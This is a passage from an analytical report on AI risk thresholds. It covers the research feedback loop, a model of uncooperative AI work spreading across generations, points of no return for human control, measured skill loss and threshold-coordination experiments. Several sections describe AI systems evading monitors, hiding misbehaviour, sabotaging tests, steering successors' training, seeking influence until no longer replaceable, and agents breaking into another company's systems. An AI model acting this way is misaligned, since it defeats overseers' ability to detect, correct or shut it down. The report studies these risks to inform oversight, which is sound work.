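The middle number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

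The real gain is probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Even if that is true, productivity rose by only 9 per cent per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. With that figure, the product of the three numbers is a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

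Other plausible inputs would reverse this conclusion. The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight, each of those would have been worth 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent per point if the other inputs were unchanged. But they think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research.

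In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the share itself.

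### What happens after the threshold

Crossing this threshold is a change in conditions, like the outside pressure passing its tipping value in the one-variable example, and conditions can change back. The loop weakens if research runs short of something AI can't supply, such as chips for experiments, or if AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose training a model takes two steps that cost 50 units each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls only from 100 to 50.5, and further progress on that step can save at most another 0.5. Governments could also intervene, as could local opponents, who stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

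Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes AI self-improvement with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each gain in research ability leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and when it is below 1, the gains die away. In one of his simulations, the number rises slightly above 1 and falls back as research gets harder. The simulated AI still reaches the level he labels general intelligence after 12.9 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. He chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts, but the simulation shows that progress made while the number is above 1 remains after the feedback weakens.

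The threshold is also hard to detect. If the reproduction number is 1.1 and each cycle takes half a year, Burtsev's equations imply that the effect of a small extra gain takes at least 3.6 years to double. Research could therefore cross the threshold without anyone noticing a change of pace. Fast progress doesn't prove that research has crossed it either, because a company can also speed up by buying more chips.

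An industry can be above the threshold even when no single company is. Suppose each gain at one of three companies leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.2 times as large at each of the other two. Each company's own number is 0.7, but the industry's is 1.1. If one company stopped both its research and its exchanges with the others, the number for the remaining two would be 0.9.

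Faster research is dangerous mainly because it leaves less time for everything else. In the table's r = 2 column, a six-month safety test would finish within the first doubling of research capacity. If the test began at the start of the fifth doubling, capacity would double more than twice before the results came in.

### A model of oversight

Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which AI agents that work against their developers' intentions influence the training of their successors or sabotage the tests meant to catch them. Each generation could then pass its faults to a more capable one. EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a mathematical model of this process in 2026.

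The model divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into two kinds. Cooperative work helps to keep future systems under human oversight. Uncooperative work makes them harder to oversee or correct, and tends to produce successors that do the same. A single AI system can do both kinds. The main equation describes the uncooperative share of the work, q:

q′ = γ(Fu/F − q)

F is the amount of new AI labour and Fu is the uncooperative part of it, so Fu/F is the uncooperative share of new work. If Fu/F is higher than the present share, q, then q rises. The constant γ, set at 1.75, controls how quickly new systems replace old ones. The left-hand side is the change in q as total AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7. The model therefore measures time by the growth of AI labour, with an assumed doubling time of about five months.

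The uncooperative part of new work is

Fu = (1 − D)(L + kq)

- L is leakage, the uncooperative work that people and cooperative AI produce by mistake. The central estimate is 6.2 per cent of what they do.
- kq is self-propagation, the uncooperative work that existing uncooperative work produces. The central estimate of k is 1, which means that it reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative work does.
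- D is the share of misbehaviour that developers have both detected and repaired. The central estimate for today is 28 per cent, because they detect half of it and have repaired 56 per cent of what they detect.

The model starts with q at 5 per cent and five units of human labour for every unit of AI labour. Leakage is then 0.062 × (0.95 + 5) = 0.37, and Fu is 0.72 × (0.37 + 0.05) = 0.30. F is 5.9, slightly less than the six units of labour, because some repairs discard work. The uncooperative share of new work, Fu/F, is about 5.1 per cent, so q hardly changes.

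Now suppose AI labour has grown so much that human labour hardly counts, while q is still 5 per cent. Leakage is 0.062 × 0.95 = 0.059, Fu is 0.72 × (0.059 + 0.05) = 0.078, and F is 0.98. The uncooperative share of new work is 8 per cent, so q rises. This happens even though neither people nor AI have become more careless, because existing uncooperative work now makes up a much larger part of everything that shapes the next generation.

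Detection also gets harder as q rises. In the model, cooperative AI and people build monitoring tools, while uncooperative AI works on evading them. Growing automation also creates new things to monitor, even without any evasion. The share of misbehaviour detected is m/(m + e), where m is the accumulated monitoring and e the accumulated difficulty. EleutherAI assumes that a unit of uncooperative labour adds twice as much to e as a unit of cooperative labour adds to m.

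### A plateau near 25 per cent

With the central estimates, q rises to about 25 per cent and stays there. By then D has fallen to about 19 per cent, and the uncooperative share of new work equals the existing share. EleutherAI treats any q above 10 per cent as high risk, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary. On the central estimates, q passes 10 per cent when AI contributes ten times as much labour as people, about 1.4 years after the two contribute equally.

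The central estimates are uncertain, so EleutherAI also ran the model with many combinations of values drawn from plausible ranges. In 35 per cent of these runs, the uncooperative share ended below 10 per cent.

It then tested a simple warning signal based on the rate of misbehaviour that developers observe, which it estimates at about 2.5 per cent today. The third column of the table follows from the published results.

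| When the reading is taken | Observed misbehaviour | Worlds with this reading | Of these, worlds that end well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour equals human labour | at or below today's level | about 19% | 60% |
| AI labour equals human labour | above today's level | about 81% | 29% |
| AI labour is five times human labour | at or below today's level | about 23% | 79% |
| AI labour is five times human labour | above today's level | about 77% | 22% |

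The later reading is more reliable, but it leaves less time to respond. Both also raise many false alarms. When AI and human labour are equal, about 23 of every 35 worlds that end well show more observed misbehaviour than today.

A low rate of observed misbehaviour does not guarantee safety either. For every sampled path that ends well, another ends badly, and the observed rates on the two paths stay within two percentage points of each other indefinitely. Observers see only the product of q and the share detected. An observed rate of about 2.5 per cent could mean that 5 per cent of the work is uncooperative and developers detect half of it. It could also mean that 40 per cent is uncooperative and they detect about 7 per cent of it, although EleutherAI considers detection that poor unlikely today.

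If a new generation of models suddenly behaves much worse, observed misbehaviour rises before the models have had time to develop ways of hiding it. A gradual decline may produce no such rise. The true rate of misbehaviour must be at least as high as the observed rate, so observing a rate of 20 per cent is good evidence of danger. A low observed rate is only weak evidence of safety because the models may be hiding misbehaviour.

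### Why one early correction fades

In the central case, q levels off near 25 per cent whatever share of uncooperative work developers start with, because leakage and self-propagation continue at the same rates.

The effect of a single later correction fades for the same reason. Suppose human labour is negligible, q has reached 10 per cent, and developers retrain their models thoroughly enough to cut q to 1 per cent. If nothing else changes, the equations imply that q will return to 10 per cent after AI labour has doubled about two and a half times, which takes roughly a year.

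Only a lasting change in the rates can keep q below 10 per cent. EleutherAI calculated how large each change would have to be if everything else stayed at its central estimate:

| Lasting change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| less leakage from AI labour | about half the central estimate |
| weaker self-propagation | k below 0.7 instead of 1 |
| more monitoring | about three times as much |
| faster repair of known problems | about six times as fast |

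Repair has a limit, because developers can only fix what they have detected. Even extremely fast repair leaves q at about 8 per cent.

The threshold that matters here is therefore in the parameters rather than in the state, q. The equations also have a threshold in q, a separatrix at about 93 per cent with the central estimates and negligible human labour, above which q drifts to 100 per cent. Below it, a lasting improvement works even if it comes late. For example, tripling the monitoring when q is already 25 per cent brings q down to just below 10 per cent.

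That reassuring result depends on EleutherAI's model leaving out two effects. A workforce that was one-quarter uncooperative might sabotage the new monitoring, and the cooperative part might be too small to repair everything it found. EleutherAI says the model is less informative once q is above 10 per cent. The model therefore gives little evidence about how late a lasting change could come and still work.

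Faster research could also push oversight past its own threshold, even if the AI systems behaved no worse. The model assumes that repair speeds up in proportion to growth in AI labour, so faster growth leads along the same path in less calendar time. But EleutherAI estimated the repair rate from Anthropic's published tests, in which known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months. If AI labour doubled every two months and repairs still took as long as they do now, the repair rate in the equations would fall from 1.27 to 0.5. Instead of reaching a plateau, q would then keep rising towards 100 per cent.

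### How much weight the results can bear

EleutherAI describes the model as less rigorous than typical academic work and lists its weaknesses in detail. The most important may be that it treats all observed misbehaviour as self-propagating, when most misbehaviour today is not. For example, an agent that cheats on a coding task does not usually cause its successors to cheat. EleutherAI expects this to change as AI takes over more of the work, but has not measured how quickly. If only a tenth of misbehaviour is self-propagating, the plateau is about 1.5 per cent instead of 25.

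The model also keeps its rates constant. Leakage could rise as AI systems take on broader goals that conflict more often with cooperation. Self-propagation could rise because the kinds of misbehaviour that spread best will make up a growing share of the total. It could also vary from month to month, for instance if agents found a new way to influence training data before developers blocked it. When EleutherAI added large variations to self-propagation and leakage, the share of worlds that ended well fell from 35 per cent to between 20 and 27 per cent.

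Several estimates have little evidence behind them. The value of 1 for self-propagation is a starting assumption, and EleutherAI says it has no strong reason to think that the advantage of evasion over monitoring is 2 rather than 10. The detection figure comes from artificial tests, in which monitors caught between 30 and 90 per cent of hidden tasks, and from records of how often organisations detect their own security breaches. The leakage estimate assumes that today's level of misbehaviour is roughly stable. The 35 per cent therefore depends on the chosen ranges and is not a forecast.

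The model has passed one modest test. It predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same older AI systems, and Anthropic's published results show this. However, the AI models that judge the answers also changed between audits, so stricter judging may explain some of the increase. Many other accounts of AI development would make the same prediction, so the result gives little reason to prefer this one.

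The conclusion about lasting changes is more reliable than the figures because it doesn't depend on their exact values. As long as leakage continues and only one plateau is within reach, removing some uncooperative work without changing the rates only moves q back to an earlier point on the same path.

### What developers could measure

EleutherAI proposes that developers run every generation of audits on every generation of models. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of its tasks and the first audit detects half of those cases, giving an observed rate of 2.5 per cent. The share detected is m/(m + e), where m is the accumulated monitoring and e is a constant equal to m at the time of the first audit. If m triples, the share detected rises from 50 to 75 per cent and the observed rate rises to 3.75 per cent. The observed rate reaches 4.5 per cent when m is nine times its original size,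 and 4.75 per cent at 19 times. As the rate levels off near 5 per cent, developers can see that the first audit missed about half of the misbehaviour.

Developers could then track how much each year's audits had missed, and so whether monitoring was getting better or worse. But the figures would also level off if audits had stopped improving, so auditors would need separate evidence that their methods still find new problems in recent models.

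This work is possible only if developers save the models, the audits and a representative sample of the tasks that agents carried out while building other AI. Some of this material is hard to preserve because agents often search the web, and the pages they read may change.

Researchers need to study self-propagation separately. They could use simulations to test how well agents pass on their behaviour to their successors. Simulations would let them search for the most effective strategies, but might not resemble real development. Researchers could also trace real failures to their causes and check whether an earlier model's behaviour had contributed. That evidence would be more realistic, but it would come late and be hard to turn into a rate. EleutherAI doubts that any single experiment could settle the question.

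Most of these measurements describe the past, and a company whose AI labour doubles every five months may be using newer models by the time it has them. EleutherAI suggests building new AI with older, better-tested models instead of the latest ones. This would give developers more time to find a model's faults before it could pass them on to its successors.

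## Loss of human control over AI: where the point of no return would lie

Measuring how AI systems behave helps only while people can still act on the results. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that anyone planning to reduce the risk from AI should ask when people will lose that ability, which could be years before AI systems visibly take control. Suppose AI systems would take control in 2045, but nobody could prevent it after 2038. A ten-year programme to train safety researchers that began in 2030 would finish in 2040, two years too late to help prevent the takeover.

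Kokotajlo gave three examples of situations in which people are still in charge but it is already too late:

- A company has a superhuman AI under containment and nobody knows how to make it safe. Rivals are about to build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to.
- Weaker AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, while their abilities improve faster than the methods for keeping them safe.
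- AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government or AI company will take the risk seriously.

He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about delayed harms, such as those from climate change. Ord recommends focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than when the harm occurs.

### Whether there is a single point

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay objected that the date of the point of no return depends on which interventions are available, and Kokotajlo agreed. The commenter also doubted that influence over something as complicated as AI development ends on a particular day, arguing that people lose it gradually and may have lost some decades ago. Kokotajlo replied that he meant the time when people lose most of the influence they still have. Locating that time would require a cut-off, like the 0.1 chance of success in the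 study of robot controllers, and he did not propose one.

Political will can return after it is lost. A government that refuses to restrict AI this year may change its mind after an accident or an election. Two of Kokotajlo's examples depend on what voters, companies and governments want, so the losses they describe may be temporary rather than permanent.

A lack of will to act can become a point of no return in two ways. People may lose the means to act while they are unwilling to use them, or their unwillingness may become self-sustaining, for instance if companies that profit from AI gain enough influence over laws and public opinion to prevent any change. In both cases, finding the point of no return requires examining what people can still do as well as what they currently want.

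### A sudden loss

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to a permanent catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, a sudden, large-scale event causes human extinction or damage from which humanity cannot recover. The usual illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an extremely capable AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI would resist being switched off because it could then make no more paperclips.

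*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how people could lose control of AI systems that had behaved well for years. Training keeps whichever systems perform well. A system that seeks influence for its own ends would also perform well, because people would then give it more influence. It would lose that influence if it misbehaved while people could still replace it.

Eventually society might depend on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together. The influence-seeking systems among them would then no longer have a reason to behave well. Christiano expects the failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery would first become impossible then. One system's failure would then disrupt others.

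If Christiano's argument is right, the point of no return comes before the behaviour that would reveal it, so behavioural tests would look normal until people could no longer respond. Christiano adds that if developers are good at stopping small failures, there may be no medium-sized failure to alert everyone else. The argument depends on training producing influence-seeking systems, and Christiano says he does not know how often it would.

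### A gradual loss

On Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" route, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse. The collapse is sudden, but the point of no return could come long before it, when society can no longer withstand the kind of shock that is bound to happen eventually. Kasirzadeh says critical thresholds would have to draw on risk assessments, past trends and expert opinion, but leaves evaluating them to other work.

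*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of control that could happen without a collapse, and even if every AI system did what its operator asked. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Companies need people as workers and as customers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human workers lose out to companies that don't, and people have less money with which to influence what the economy produces.

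Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded mainly by oil already depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by taxes on AI companies. Taxing those companies to pay everyone an income would prevent poverty, but it would also leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

These losses reinforce one another, since economic power can buy political influence, which can protect economic power. That alone does not prove there is a point of no return, because the process would keep going only if each loss caused a further one at least as large, as with the reproduction number for AI self-improvement. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues is qualitative, so it can't establish whether the losses would meet that condition. They propose measuring the share of economic output that goes to AI and the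 share of major company decisions that AI makes, which would at least show how fast the change was happening.

Christiano also describes a gradual route, in which AI makes it easier to pursue whatever people can measure. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime and end up suppressing complaints. People would correct such failures at first, but the corrections would become too complicated to manage without AI. He expects many people would sense that something was wrong while others pointed to rising wealth, and that there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

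### What recovery would require

Recovering control after either a sudden failure or gradual dependence requires people who can do the AI systems' work, a way to shut the systems down, and institutions able to decide to do so. These requirements differ in their details between the two cases.

| Capacity | To recover from a sudden failure | To recover from gradual dependence |
|---|---|---|
| skilled people | enough engineers, doctors and officials to run essential services without AI straight away | teachers and students who still learn the work and can judge what AI produces |
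| a way to shut systems down | controls that the AI cannot disable, and a record of where every copy runs | substitutes, so that stopping the AI does not also stop hospitals and food supplies |
| institutions able to decide | someone with the authority to act within hours | courts, elections and agencies that can overrule those who profit from AI |

If people lost control of AI suddenly, the loss of shutdown control would be the hardest to reverse, because systems that people cannot stop could obstruct every other remedy. Shutdown can be slow even when nothing resists it, as it was after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If the loss were gradual, people could relearn skills and build substitutes, given time and money. Political and economic power is harder to regain, because those who hold it can refuse to give it back.

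In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) propose that AI should never have three kinds of authority: to make decisions that are very hard to reverse, to directly control critical resources such as weapons or large computing centres, and to expand its own powers without outside approval. They present a theorem that humans keep control if these limits hold. The theorem adds little to the limits, because its proof assumes that the authority left to humans outweighs whatever the AI has. It also can't guarantee that the limits will last. Shu and Wei expect competition to push organisations to relax them, since human review takes time and money.

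### Lock-in of power and values

Most people could lose control permanently even if AI still obeyed someone. Kulveit and colleagues point out that every government so far has needed people to enforce its orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay, and a population can revolt as a last resort. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse, and AI surveillance could identify a protest movement before it grew large enough to matter. A small group could then keep power without anyone else's cooperation. The fall of past dictatorships is weak evidence that such a regime would fall too, because all of them depended on people.

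Fixing an AI system's values could also be a point of no return. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that people might deliberately give AI systems unchangeable values, to protect those values from manipulation or to make it easier for the systems to merge. If the values turned out to be wrong, no one could correct them, even though people had fixed them in the belief that this was safer.

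It is uncertain how long either kind of lock-in would last. Rulers who no longer needed the public could still fight one another, or lose control of their own AI. But outsiders would have no way to force a change themselves and could only wait for a mistake.

### Measured loss of skill

Skill is the easiest of these capacities to measure. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, collected results on four groups of people who had worked with AI or older forms of automation. They converted each result into a forgetting rate β, using

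β = −ln(1 − share of skill lost) / time

For the endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, this gives −ln(0.79)/12, or about 0.02 per week. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to lose half the skill at each rate.

| Group | Exposure | Result | Time to lose half the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| students with unrestricted GPT-4 | four 90-minute sessions | scored 17% lower than other students in an exam without AI | 15 sessions |
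| 19 experienced endoscopists | 12 weeks of AI assistance | detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, was 21% lower without AI | 35 weeks |
| users of satellite navigation | 3 years | spatial memory about 30% weaker, inferred from a correlation | 6 years |
| airline pilots | about 20 years of autopilot use | 38% failed basic tests of awareness of the flight | 29 years |

The figures in the table are less alike than they look. The students were compared with others learning the same material, so they may have learned less rather than forgotten anything. Students whose version of GPT-4 gave hints instead of answers showed no such deficit. The pilots' figure equates a 38 per cent failure rate with a 38 per cent loss of skill, which assumes that nearly all of them would once have passed. Their hands-on flying skills held up well.

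The endoscopist study is the most direct evidence that experienced professionals can lose a skill within months. But it included only 19 endoscopists, and differences between patients could partly explain a change over 12 weeks.

Each forgetting rate also comes from a single measurement, so the formula's exact fit to the data is not evidence for it. None of the four results shows how quickly the skill comes back with practice, which we would need to know to call the loss irreversible. Park and colleagues cite the students who received hints as a case of recovery, but by their own account the hints prevented the decline.

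### A model with a threshold in human skill

Park and colleagues built these forgetting rates into a model of how people come to depend on AI. H is human skill, from 0 to 1. D is the share of work people delegate to AI. K is the AI's ability, where 1 means it matches a human expert.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

In the first equation, people learn at a rate α from the work they still do and forget at a rate β as they delegate. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people relearn a skill they have lost entirely. In the second, people delegate more when AI is better than they are (γ) and when others delegate (δ). Delegating lowers people's skill, which makes AI better by comparison and leads them to delegate more.

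The equations have two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation, the other with no skill and full delegation. The skilled state is stable while K is below 1 and disappears at K = 1, because even the best human is then no better than the AI. Based on the equations alone, the tipping point is therefore K = 1.

The lower threshold that Park and colleagues emphasise, K* ≈ 0.85, comes from simulations of 100 people with random variation. Chance pushes some of them across the separatrix early. Average skill stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80, then falls to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. Changing the other inputs moved the threshold to between 0.82 and 0.92.

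The simulations produce a sharp drop if the loop exists, but the loop is an assumption, and Park and colleagues call K* a hypothesis that still needs testing. They fit the model closely to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But they set D to each country's internet use, so this tested only the first equation, and the threshold depends on the second. Internet use is also a poor stand-in for delegating work to AI, and many other things changed in schools over those two decades.

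Park and colleagues also estimated K by dividing AI scores on professional and coding tests by human scores. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. On that measure, AI passed the threshold more than three years ago. They treat the estimates as upper bounds because doing well on a test is easier than doing a job.

The paper's strongest claim is that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. This can be checked with the first equation. If people stop delegating altogether (D = 0), skill takes about 4.6/α to grow from zero to one half, and about 2.1/α to get there from one tenth. Skill therefore always returns, but losing the last tenth of it roughly doubles the recovery time.

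The recovery time of centuries comes from the very low α fitted to the school scores, 0.013, which gives about 350 years if the unit is one year. This value probably reflects how slowly national averages change. It can't be the speed at which people learn mathematics, since children start near zero and reach the national average after about ten years of school. Recovery could take a generation or less where teachers and textbooks survive, and much longer where they do not. This reading fits Park and colleagues' advice to protect training programmes, written records and apprenticeships.

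The imitation term also helps make the dependent state permanent. In the equations, full delegation remains stable even if K falls to zero, so people would keep delegating to a useless AI because everyone else did. In reality they would probably stop, though by then they might need the skill urgently.

Compulsory practice helps in the simulations, but less than the headline figure suggests. At K = 0.90, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI raises skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92 per cent more skill, but that is still less than a third of full skill. Doing two fifths of tasks without AI raises skill to 0.53. American aviation regulators already recommend that pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight.

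### A model that starts from a threshold

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, studies how likely very large losses are if AI has a tipping point. In the model, some condition *a*, such as the computing power used in training, varies at random. The system is safe until *a* passes a critical value, then jumps to a state that causes enormous harm. Perrier derives that the probability of a very large loss is nearly the same as the probability that *a* passes this value. If so, keeping *a* well below its critical value would limit the risk of catastrophe.

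The result needs every crossing, however slight, to cause an enormous loss. Perrier's own example behaves differently. Its landscape is

V = x³ − ax

A resting state requires the slope, 3x² − a, to be zero. When a is negative, there is no resting state, so the example lacks the safe state that the model assumes. When a is positive, there is a stable resting state at x = √(a/3), which rises smoothly from zero as a increases. If the loss is proportional to x, a must go a hundred times as far past the threshold to make the loss ten times as large, and catastrophes would be much rarer than crossings of the threshold.

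The model also does not help find the boundary. Perrier leaves open what *a* measures, and suggests it could also be the strength of attacks on an AI system. The threshold and the jump are both assumptions, so the model is not evidence that AI development has either.

### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual loss of control leave out the people who would fight it. He says both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects protest, political conflict and different choices in different countries, any of which could slow or reverse the trend. The expectation of very powerful AI could also cause upheaval, whether or not such AI was close, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

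Local opponents stopped some American data-centre projects in early 2026, which is already a small sign of resistance. The criticism is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss attempts to push back and argue that many would only move the problem elsewhere. Christiano also expects movements for reform, but thinks they would be poorly directed and that countries that slowed down would fall behind.

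The disagreement is largely about whether resistance would still work once people were no longer needed. A strike puts pressure on an employer who needs workers, but much less on one who can replace them with AI. Jedlička's historical evidence comes entirely from societies that needed people, so it cannot show what would happen in one that did not. For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues have no past case in which the process they describe ran to its end.

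Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people can still withhold their labour and their votes still count. Slow adoption of AI would give regulators, unions and courts time to respond before people lost that leverage. Kulveit and colleagues forecast that AI will spread faster than regulators can adapt, and the argument is much weaker if that forecast is wrong.

### What would count as permanent

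In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) raise a different objection to these arguments: neither failure to recover by a particular date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that recovery is impossible. By their definition, humanity is permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over its future and has permanently lost any realistic way to regain it. Heavy dependence on AI does not meet this definition, even if it lasts a long time.

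This sets a high standard of proof, which waiting can't meet, however long it goes on. It requires evidence about what would make the loss last. A country with no engineers who can run its power grid without AI might recover in 20 years if it could still open training colleges. If whoever controlled the AI could close those colleges, and nobody could take that control away, there would be a reason to expect the loss to last.

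Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against counting only catastrophes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a worldwide AI catastrophe is 5 per cent and the chance of avoiding permanent loss after one is 90 per cent. The risk of permanent loss through catastrophe is then 0.5 per cent. If the chance of permanent loss without any catastrophe is 2 per cent, the total risk is 2.5 per cent, and four fifths of it comes from gradual loss.

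## Deciding when to stop if the threshold is unknown

Nobody knows where the point of no return for human control of AI lies, and good evidence about it may come too late to use. People still have to decide whether to stop, and often several companies or countries have to stop together. Economists have studied how groups behave when they must stop before a threshold they can't locate. They have also studied the value of postponing an irreversible decision.

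### A game with a hidden threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each player in the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, players announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding personal pledge.

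Groups that knew they needed 150 chips bought 151 on average, and eight of the ten avoided the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than pledged. For ten other groups, a computerised wheel picked the threshold after the players had bought their chips, with any number from 100 to 200 equally likely. These groups had pledged slightly more than the groups that knew the threshold, but they bought only 77 chips on average, and none avoided the loss.

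Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have the same harmful effect. All ten groups avoided the loss when the threshold was known, even though the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

Buying all 200 chips would have made every group safe. Each player would have spent €11 and received €10 back, a net cost of €1 to escape a loss of €15. The difficulty lies in what a single chip achieves. Suppose the other players have done their part and one player is considering the last expensive chip. If the threshold is known, that chip saves the player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of width R, the chip lowers the chance of the loss by only 1/R. Buying it pays only if

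15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1

In the condition 15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1, R is the width of the range, 15/R is the expected saving from the chip, 0.05 is the payment the player gets for it, and 1 is its price. The condition holds when R is at most about 15.8. If the range is wider, each player does better by leaving the last chips to others, and since all of them can reason this way, the group falls short.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction with ranges on either side of 15.8. The first and last rows of the table appear to come from the groups in the earlier experiment, so the three middle rows are the new evidence.

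| Threshold | What the last chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| known to be 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | none | 18% |

Cooperation broke down as the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20, as the calculation predicts. In these games, a rough idea of where the threshold lay helped hardly more than a very poor one.

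Real negotiators usually don't even know the range. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that uncertainty did the most harm when players knew neither the threshold nor the odds of its possible values. Groups did better when some players showed early that they were willing to contribute.

### Warnings that arrive halfway

Both experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg gave players one decision. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) spread the decision over ten rounds so that a warning could arrive partway through. Six players started with $40 each and could contribute up to $4 a round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each player lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

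Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. Groups told only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42 per cent chance, much better than in the single-decision game. A warning after round 5 that narrowed the range to $84–156 did not help, and the chance was 38 per cent. Narrowing the range to $108–132 raised the chance to 61 per cent, though with so few groups this could be due to luck.

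Even with the precise warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range. Only 20 per cent of groups paid in the $132 that would make them safe, though it cost $2 more per player than a target of $120.

A warning can also show that the threshold is closer than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a later experiment by the same researchers, tested this with 750 people in groups of five. Some groups began with an expected threshold of 100 tokens and learned halfway through that it was about 150. These groups contributed much more after the warning. Even so, only 28 per cent reached 150 after a rough warning and 36 per cent after a precise one, compared with 64 per cent of the groups that knew from the start that they needed 150.

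Anyone can calculate this game's point of no return. Five players who can each contribute up to 4 tokens a round can add at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group with fewer than 50 at the halfway point can no longer reach 150. A group with 60 could still succeed when the warning came, but it would need 90 of the remaining 100 tokens, so its players could withhold only 10 between them.

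The players risked small sums and faced no elections, lobbyists or rivals outside the game, so the experiments are better evidence about incentives than about how often real agreements fail. They suggest that better forecasts will help cooperation only if the forecasts are very precise, and published forecasts for the Atlantic circulation differ by centuries or more. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so countries had a reason to join whether or not they feared a threshold.

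### The value of keeping a choice open

A single decision-maker has no free riders to worry about but still has to choose between acting now and learning more. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the usual way of comparing costs and benefits is biased towards actions that cannot be undone. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He called the result the "irreversibility effect" in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*.

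The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that its owner can clear for farming now, clear later or keep. The forest may prove very valuable, for example because of its species, and the owner will know by the next period. In the OECD's figures, keeping the forest in both periods is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it now and clearing it later is worth 140. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing at once is worth 200.

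An owner who compares averages gets 190 for keeping the forest for good, since that is halfway between 320 and 60, and therefore clears it for 200. An owner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't. That is worth 320 half the time and 140 the other half, or 230 on average, so waiting is better than clearing now. The general formula, as Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives it, amounts to

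option value = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear])

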